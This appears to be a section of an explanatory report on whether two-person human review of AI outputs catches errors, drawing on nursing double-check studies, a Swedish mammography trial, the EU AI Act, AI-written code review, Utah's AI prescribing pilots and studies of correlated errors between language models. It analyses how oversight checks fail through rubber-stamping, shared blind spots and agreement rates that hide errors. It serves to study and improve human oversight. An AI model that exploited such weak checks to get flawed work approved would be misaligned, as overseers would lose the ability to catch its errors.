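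Another weakness of a system that alerts only when its result differs from the pharmacist's is that no message appears if both make the same mistake. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial about AI that screens medication orders, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. Skitka's students made omission errors in this situation.

None of these experiments had two pharmacists check the same bottle with AI help, so nobody knows how many of the AI's mistakes a second pharmacist would catch. Each pharmacist might rely on the other as well as on the AI. But even a partly independent second check could catch some of the wrong medicines that the first pharmacist misses.

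### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for relying on a machine comes from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read each of the scans with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest, so the AI replaced the second reader for lower-risk scans. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

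Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, specificity (the share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear) was 98.5% in both groups. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The detection rates depend on interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 women with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which was its aim.

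The detection rate improved mostly because screening found more cancers, not because there were fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. If the additional 80 or so would all have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 80 instead of 11. Many of them must have been slower-growing cancers that would have come to light later or perhaps never. Early treatment may help some of those women, but others may get treatment they do not need.

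Even so, AI-supported reading was at least as good as two radiologists on all of these measures, with less work. The most likely reason is that a radiologist and an AI miss different cancers more often than two radiologists do. By the correlation formula in the previous section, a less accurate checker can catch more of what the first person missed than a more accurate one can, if its misses overlap less with the first person's. AI-supported reading also used risk scores to assign the second radiologist to the cases where a second opinion was most likely to matter.

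The make-up of a checking team can therefore matter more than its size. No group in the trial had both AI and two radiologists for every scan, so the trial cannot show whether a second radiologist still helps once AI is available. It also tested the risk scores and the marks on the scans together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit.

A low score could still make a radiologist less careful, and no second person would read that scan. The trial's overall results include any cancers missed this way, so the benefits were not outweighed by these misses. They might outweigh the benefits at a clinic with different software or less experienced radiologists.

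### Tasks with and without a later answer

The Swedish researchers could judge the AI because many missed cancers were eventually diagnosed. They could link each diagnosis to an earlier scan and see whether the radiologists had cleared it. This ground truth doesn't depend on another reviewer's opinion, but it is incomplete, since a slow cancer that everyone missed may stay hidden for years.

A wrong pill in a bottle is even easier to judge, because anyone can compare the pill's marking with a reference. For other decisions, the right answer may never become clear. Suppose an AI recommends a lower dose of a heart medicine for a frail patient, two pharmacists approve it, and the patient dies a month later. The dose may have been too low, or the patient might have died on any dose. If the patient recovers, nobody has much reason to look at the decision again.

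If a hospital doesn't later learn the correct answer, it can still count how often reviewers agree with the AI and with each other, but two people who accept the same mistake also agree. The hospital can't tell whether a second reviewer is catching errors, whether reviewers are becoming complacent, or which cases most need two people. It is also hard to give each reviewer feedback, as it is with real doses on a ward.

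Planted errors can partly fill the gap. Airports already insert pictures of fake threats into luggage X-rays, mainly so that screeners see threats more often, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. An organisation could plant errors in an AI's output and give each reviewer feedback on their results. This would only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

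## Would a two-person review rule for AI outputs catch errors?

A two-person rule would probably catch some errors that one reviewer would miss, as long as both people check separately and have enough time. If an organisation just splits its existing review time between two people, it may catch fewer errors than before. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on AI outputs in a trial, so the closest evidence comes from studies of nurses, pharmacists and people who monitor machines. The results suggest asking whether a rule limits the volume of work, hides the first reviewer's verdict from the second, measures how many errors each person catches, and leaves a record that contains more than the two reviewers' signatures.

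### The EU rule on biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a name in a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the Act's human oversight rules, an organisation may not act on a match unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

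The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover.

Organisations do not have to follow the rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the general start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification.

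The word "separately" is promising, but the Act doesn't say whether the second person may see the first person's decision. According to *Recital 73*, the Act's explanatory text on this point as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system. That person may already have chosen the image, run the search and formed an opinion, much like the nurse who prepared the dose.

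Both people also start from the system's answer. Skitka's flight crews did too, and two people did no better than one. An organisation could make the check more independent by showing each person the camera image beside several similar faces, without revealing which one the system picked. The Act does not require this, though it does require that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias. Skitka's training about that bias did not help crews notice unannounced events.

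The record of a two-person review may contain little more than the reviewers' names. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists what these systems must log at a minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It does not include how long each person looked or what each concluded alone. The recital adds that an automatic log of the separate verifications could be enough, and that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

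None of these provisions limits how many matches a person may verify in an hour or requires anyone to measure how many false matches that person catches. Technical standards could still add such requirements. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, noted in December 2025 that a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development.

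The rule also protects only against false matches. Because both people must confirm a match, either can stop a false one, but this also makes correct matches more likely to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will block almost 10% of them. And if the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, it produces no match for anyone to review.

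### Two-person approval of AI-written code

Many software teams require a colleague to approve an engineer's change before it is added to the main code, so both the author and a reviewer have examined it. Teams can apply the same rule when an AI writes the change, but the engineer who asked for it may not have read every line. If the colleague assumes that the engineer has, the change could go through with two people's names on it and no careful review by either.

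AI tools can also produce code much faster than people can read it. Suppose each engineer in a team writes two changes a day and spends an hour reviewing two others, or 30 minutes on each. If AI triples the number of changes and the engineers still have only an hour for review, they can spend 10 minutes on each change. A rule requiring two reviewers would double the number of reviews and leave five minutes for each.

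An approval rule does not prevent this unless the team also limits the number or size of changes. The team also cannot count on reviewers to notice that they are going too fast. In Family's experiments, pharmacists worked faster and caught fewer errors in the second session but did not report a higher workload.

On most code-hosting platforms, reviewers can see each other's comments and approvals. The comments can help because one reviewer may know something about the system that the other does not. But an approval from a respected colleague gives the second reviewer a reason to relax, as in Cymek and Manzey's study, where the second checker could see that the first made almost no mistakes. A team could hide both reviews until both people have submitted them, then let them discuss any differences.

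A code review record can be more informative than two signatures on a medication chart because it usually includes the reviewers' questions and the changes that followed. But an approval without comments could mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong or that they barely looked.

Unlike many other AI outputs, code can be run, so automatic tests can catch some errors whatever the reviewers do. But if the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, it may have made the same mistake in both. A program that should convert pounds to kilograms but treats them as equal will pass a test that also treats them as equal, just as the nurse who mistook the child's weight would get the same wrong dose on a second calculation. At least one reviewer therefore needs to start from what the program is supposed to do rather than from the code.

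A team could test its reviewers by planting known bugs in practice changes. It could then tell each reviewer what they caught, since expecting individual feedback kept people from slacking off when they shared the job of monitoring a machine.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing starts with close physician review and then relaxes it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), reports that the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards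 each day. In the third stage, physicians review only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not treat severe acne.

The state's description is stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The second stage has weekly reviews, and the third has monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions. That page also covers another pilot, which may explain the differences. The number of physicians matters here because if only one approves each of Nolla's prescriptions, the pilot never has two-person review.

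With 100 patients, the physicians in the first stage are unlikely to be overworked. The state's page calls the two physicians independent but does not say whether one can see the other's decision. The pilot produces a much better record than two signatures would, because companies must report how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI refers patients to a person, and what users complain about.

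Utah considers the AI ready for less supervision when physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should make it refuse or refer a patient. This standard is the weak point because the agreement rate depends on how carefully the physicians look. The hard stops are a good test, since they have a known right answer.

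Suppose 10% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and physicians never object to a correct one. If they catch every error, they will agree with the AI 90% of the time, and the pilot cannot advance. If they catch only half the errors, they will agree 95% of the time, and the pilot can advance. If they approve everything without reading it, they will agree 100% of the time. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but for the same reason, that figure does not show how many of the recommendations were right.

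Utah also has a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, clinicians in the pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that many of their disagreements with the AI were ordinary differences of opinion. But agreement doesn't rule out errors, because the clinicians and the AI can all overlook the same drug interaction.

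The number of patients limits what even perfect reviewers could learn. If none of the first 100 patients gets a dangerous prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In the Doctronic pilot, the state has sensibly changed the threshold for lighter review from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified mostly on common, easy medicines and then prescribed a riskier one that physicians had hardly seen it handle.

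The loosening of review has critics. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter that 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members signed about the Doctronic pilot. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

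Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions is less of a problem with an AI than with a ward of nurses, because an AI may repeat its mistakes. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions, a one-off mistake has only a 10% chance of being in the sample. But if an AI makes the same mistake for 30 patients, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Even if physicians have an independent 75% chance of noticing each sampled case, the chance of catching the problem is about 90%. By then, though, some or all of the 30 patients will have received the wrong medicine, which may be acceptable for a mild acne cream but not for insulin or heparin.

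### One long review or two short ones

An organisation that introduces two-person review often has no extra staff for it. Suppose reviewers can spend a total of six minutes on each AI output, and that one person catches 75% of errors in six minutes but 60% in three. The table uses the formula for joint misses to calculate what one person taking six minutes and two people taking three minutes each would catch.

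| Arrangement | Each person catches | Correlation between misses | Errors caught in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One six-minute review | 75% | – | 75% |
| Two three-minute reviews | 60% | 0 | 84% |
| Two three-minute reviews | 60% | 0.375 | 75% |
| Two three-minute reviews | 60% | 0.5 | 72% |
| Two three-minute reviews by people who rely on each other | 54% | 0.5 | 66% |
| Two six-minute reviews | 75% | 0.5 | 84% |

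Splitting the time between two reviewers is clearly better than giving it all to one if their misses are unrelated, but slightly worse if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The two options are equal when the share of errors that both reviewers miss, 0.16 + 0.24r, equals the 0.25 that one reviewer misses, which gives a correlation of r = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

Results from the 2026 trial fall on both sides of this point. They imply a correlation of about 0.49 for all nurses, which would make one long review the better choice, but only about 0.17 for experienced nurses, in which case two short reviews would catch 80% of errors. These estimates assume that nurses perform as well in pairs as alone. If sharing the job lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 50%, two people would catch 75% even if their misses were unrelated, and with any correlation they would catch fewer errors than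 one person doing a long review.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how many more errors a reviewer misses when working twice as fast. If a three-minute review caught 70% of errors instead of 60%, two such reviews would catch about 80% even with a correlation of 0.5, and the break-even correlation would rise to about 0.76. Reilley and colleagues found only a modest drop in performance when they cut the time per prescription from 100 seconds to 60, so a small loss is plausible for simple checks.

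The loss could be much larger for complicated outputs. If a reviewer needs two minutes to read the background documents, one person has four of the six minutes left for checking. Two people splitting the six minutes have only one minute each left, because both have to do the reading. Bringing in a second reviewer also takes time not counted in this example. In the Michigan intensive care unit, nurses needed 7.5 minutes on average to find a colleague.

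The choice is easier for an organisation with twice the staff time. In the example, two six-minute reviews catch 84% of errors even with a correlation of 0.5. But a second full review of every output may not be the best use of the extra time. The Swedish breast-screening trial instead assigned the second radiologist to the highest-risk scans.

### Outputs without an answer key

The comparison with nurses is closest when reviewers have something to check the output against, as a nurse has the doctor's order. But suppose an AI summarises a patient's 200-page medical record and leaves out an old allergic reaction. Two doctors can read the summary independently, and both will miss the omission because nothing in the summary indicates it. To catch it, at least one of them has to check the record, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

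AI errors can also be harder to see than human ones. A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, without the odd phrasing or crossed-out figure that might make a reader suspicious. In Family's experiments, pharmacists missed label errors far more often than errors in package contents, and fluent AI errors resemble those label errors. They would lower each reviewer's detection rate and make both reviewers more likely to miss the same errors.

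A nurse who misreads a weight makes one wrong dose, whereas an AI that has learned a wrong conversion may get every similar case wrong. If both reviewers share the misconception, they could approve all of those cases. But a developer who learns of one such error may be able to correct it everywhere, so catching an error in an AI's output could prevent more errors than catching one on a ward. For that to happen, someone has to tell the developer, because a reviewer who only fixes the text and approves it protects just one user.

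### A second AI as the reviewer

An organisation could use another AI model as the second reviewer. This would cost far less than a human reviewer, and an earlier check would not make the second model less thorough. But the two models may make the same errors, since they are often trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice tests and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so an organisation that picks the two best models may get less independence than it expects.

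*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with larger groups of models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted on each question, the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

That is a strong argument against majority voting, but a weaker one against using a second model as a reviewer. All 15 models failed on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best model was wrong on 9.5%, so for about five in six of its mistakes, some other model had the right answer. A reviewer only has to flag a possible error, and a person can then work out which answer is right. But the 14 other models would also give different answers to many of the questions the best model got right, so the person would have a lot of false alarms to deal with.

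The 87% figure is also easy to misread because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 10 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. Their agreement when both are wrong is 80%, but the second model correctly answers half of the questions the first gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by dividing the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. In the example, that is 8 out of 30, or 27%.

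Models may be confident in the wrong answers they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several of Anthropic's Claude models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample had only 46 questions, and in one comparison, with 12 shared errors, the overlap was not statistically significant. Stronger models are also now available. Despite these limits, an organisation should not treat two confident models as independent checks on each other.

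All of these studies tested models on answering questions, not on reviewing someone else's answers. A model shown another model's answer might catch an error it would have made itself, or it might accept the answer as a primed nurse would. An organisation could test this by planting errors in the first model's work and counting how many the second one catches.

### Accountability and deterrence

Organisations also have reasons for two-person rules that do not depend on catching errors, such as accountability. If two named people approve a decision, an investigator or a court knows whom to ask about it, but one named person is enough for that. In Utah, every AI prescription goes out under the licence of one physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, also makes the company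 responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. A second name can also blur responsibility. ISMP observed that many staff see a double check mainly as a way to share responsibility.

Deterring misuse is a better reason to require a second person. An engineer who wants to hide a back door, or an official who wants to use a face search to track a former partner, has to deceive a colleague or win them over. Even a weak check can help, because the wrongdoer cannot be sure it will be weak. In Sydney, a second nurse usually took part in the required checks, though hardly ever independently. The second nurse's agreement was poor evidence that the dose was right, but he or she was still there to see what the first nurse did. A colleague who routinely approves changes without opening them would deter much less. The studies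 of nurses counted honest mistakes, so they cannot show how much misuse a second person prevents.

The strongest evidence that two-person review catches errors is still the 2026 trial, in which pairs of nurses who checked separately did better than single nurses. Some scholars want two-person rules in more areas. De Cooman (2024) argues for a "four-eyes principle" when competition authorities use AI to look for signs of cartels, partly because the software could add new biases as well as reduce old ones. Cartel cases are rare and important enough that an authority could assign two careful investigators to each. The same argument would not justify requiring two people to approve every email an AI drafts.

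In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

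*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that an inspector can check an AI system's documentation or the accuracy of its outputs against a fixed standard, but that it is much harder to test whether human oversight is effective. Counting approvals under a two-person rule doesn't solve this problem, although being easy to count is part of the rule's appeal. Some hospitals recorded nearly perfect compliance with double checks without knowing whether the nurses had checked anything separately.

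The nursing evidence supports part of Green's argument, because it shows that an organisation can require independent checks, train people to do them and still get almost none. It does not support the stronger claim that people cannot do the job, because experienced nurses in the trial caught far more errors in pairs once the researchers made sure that they checked separately. It has no bearing on whether oversight rules make the public too willing to accept bad systems, since none of the studies looked at how patients or managers decided to trust a medicine or an algorithm.
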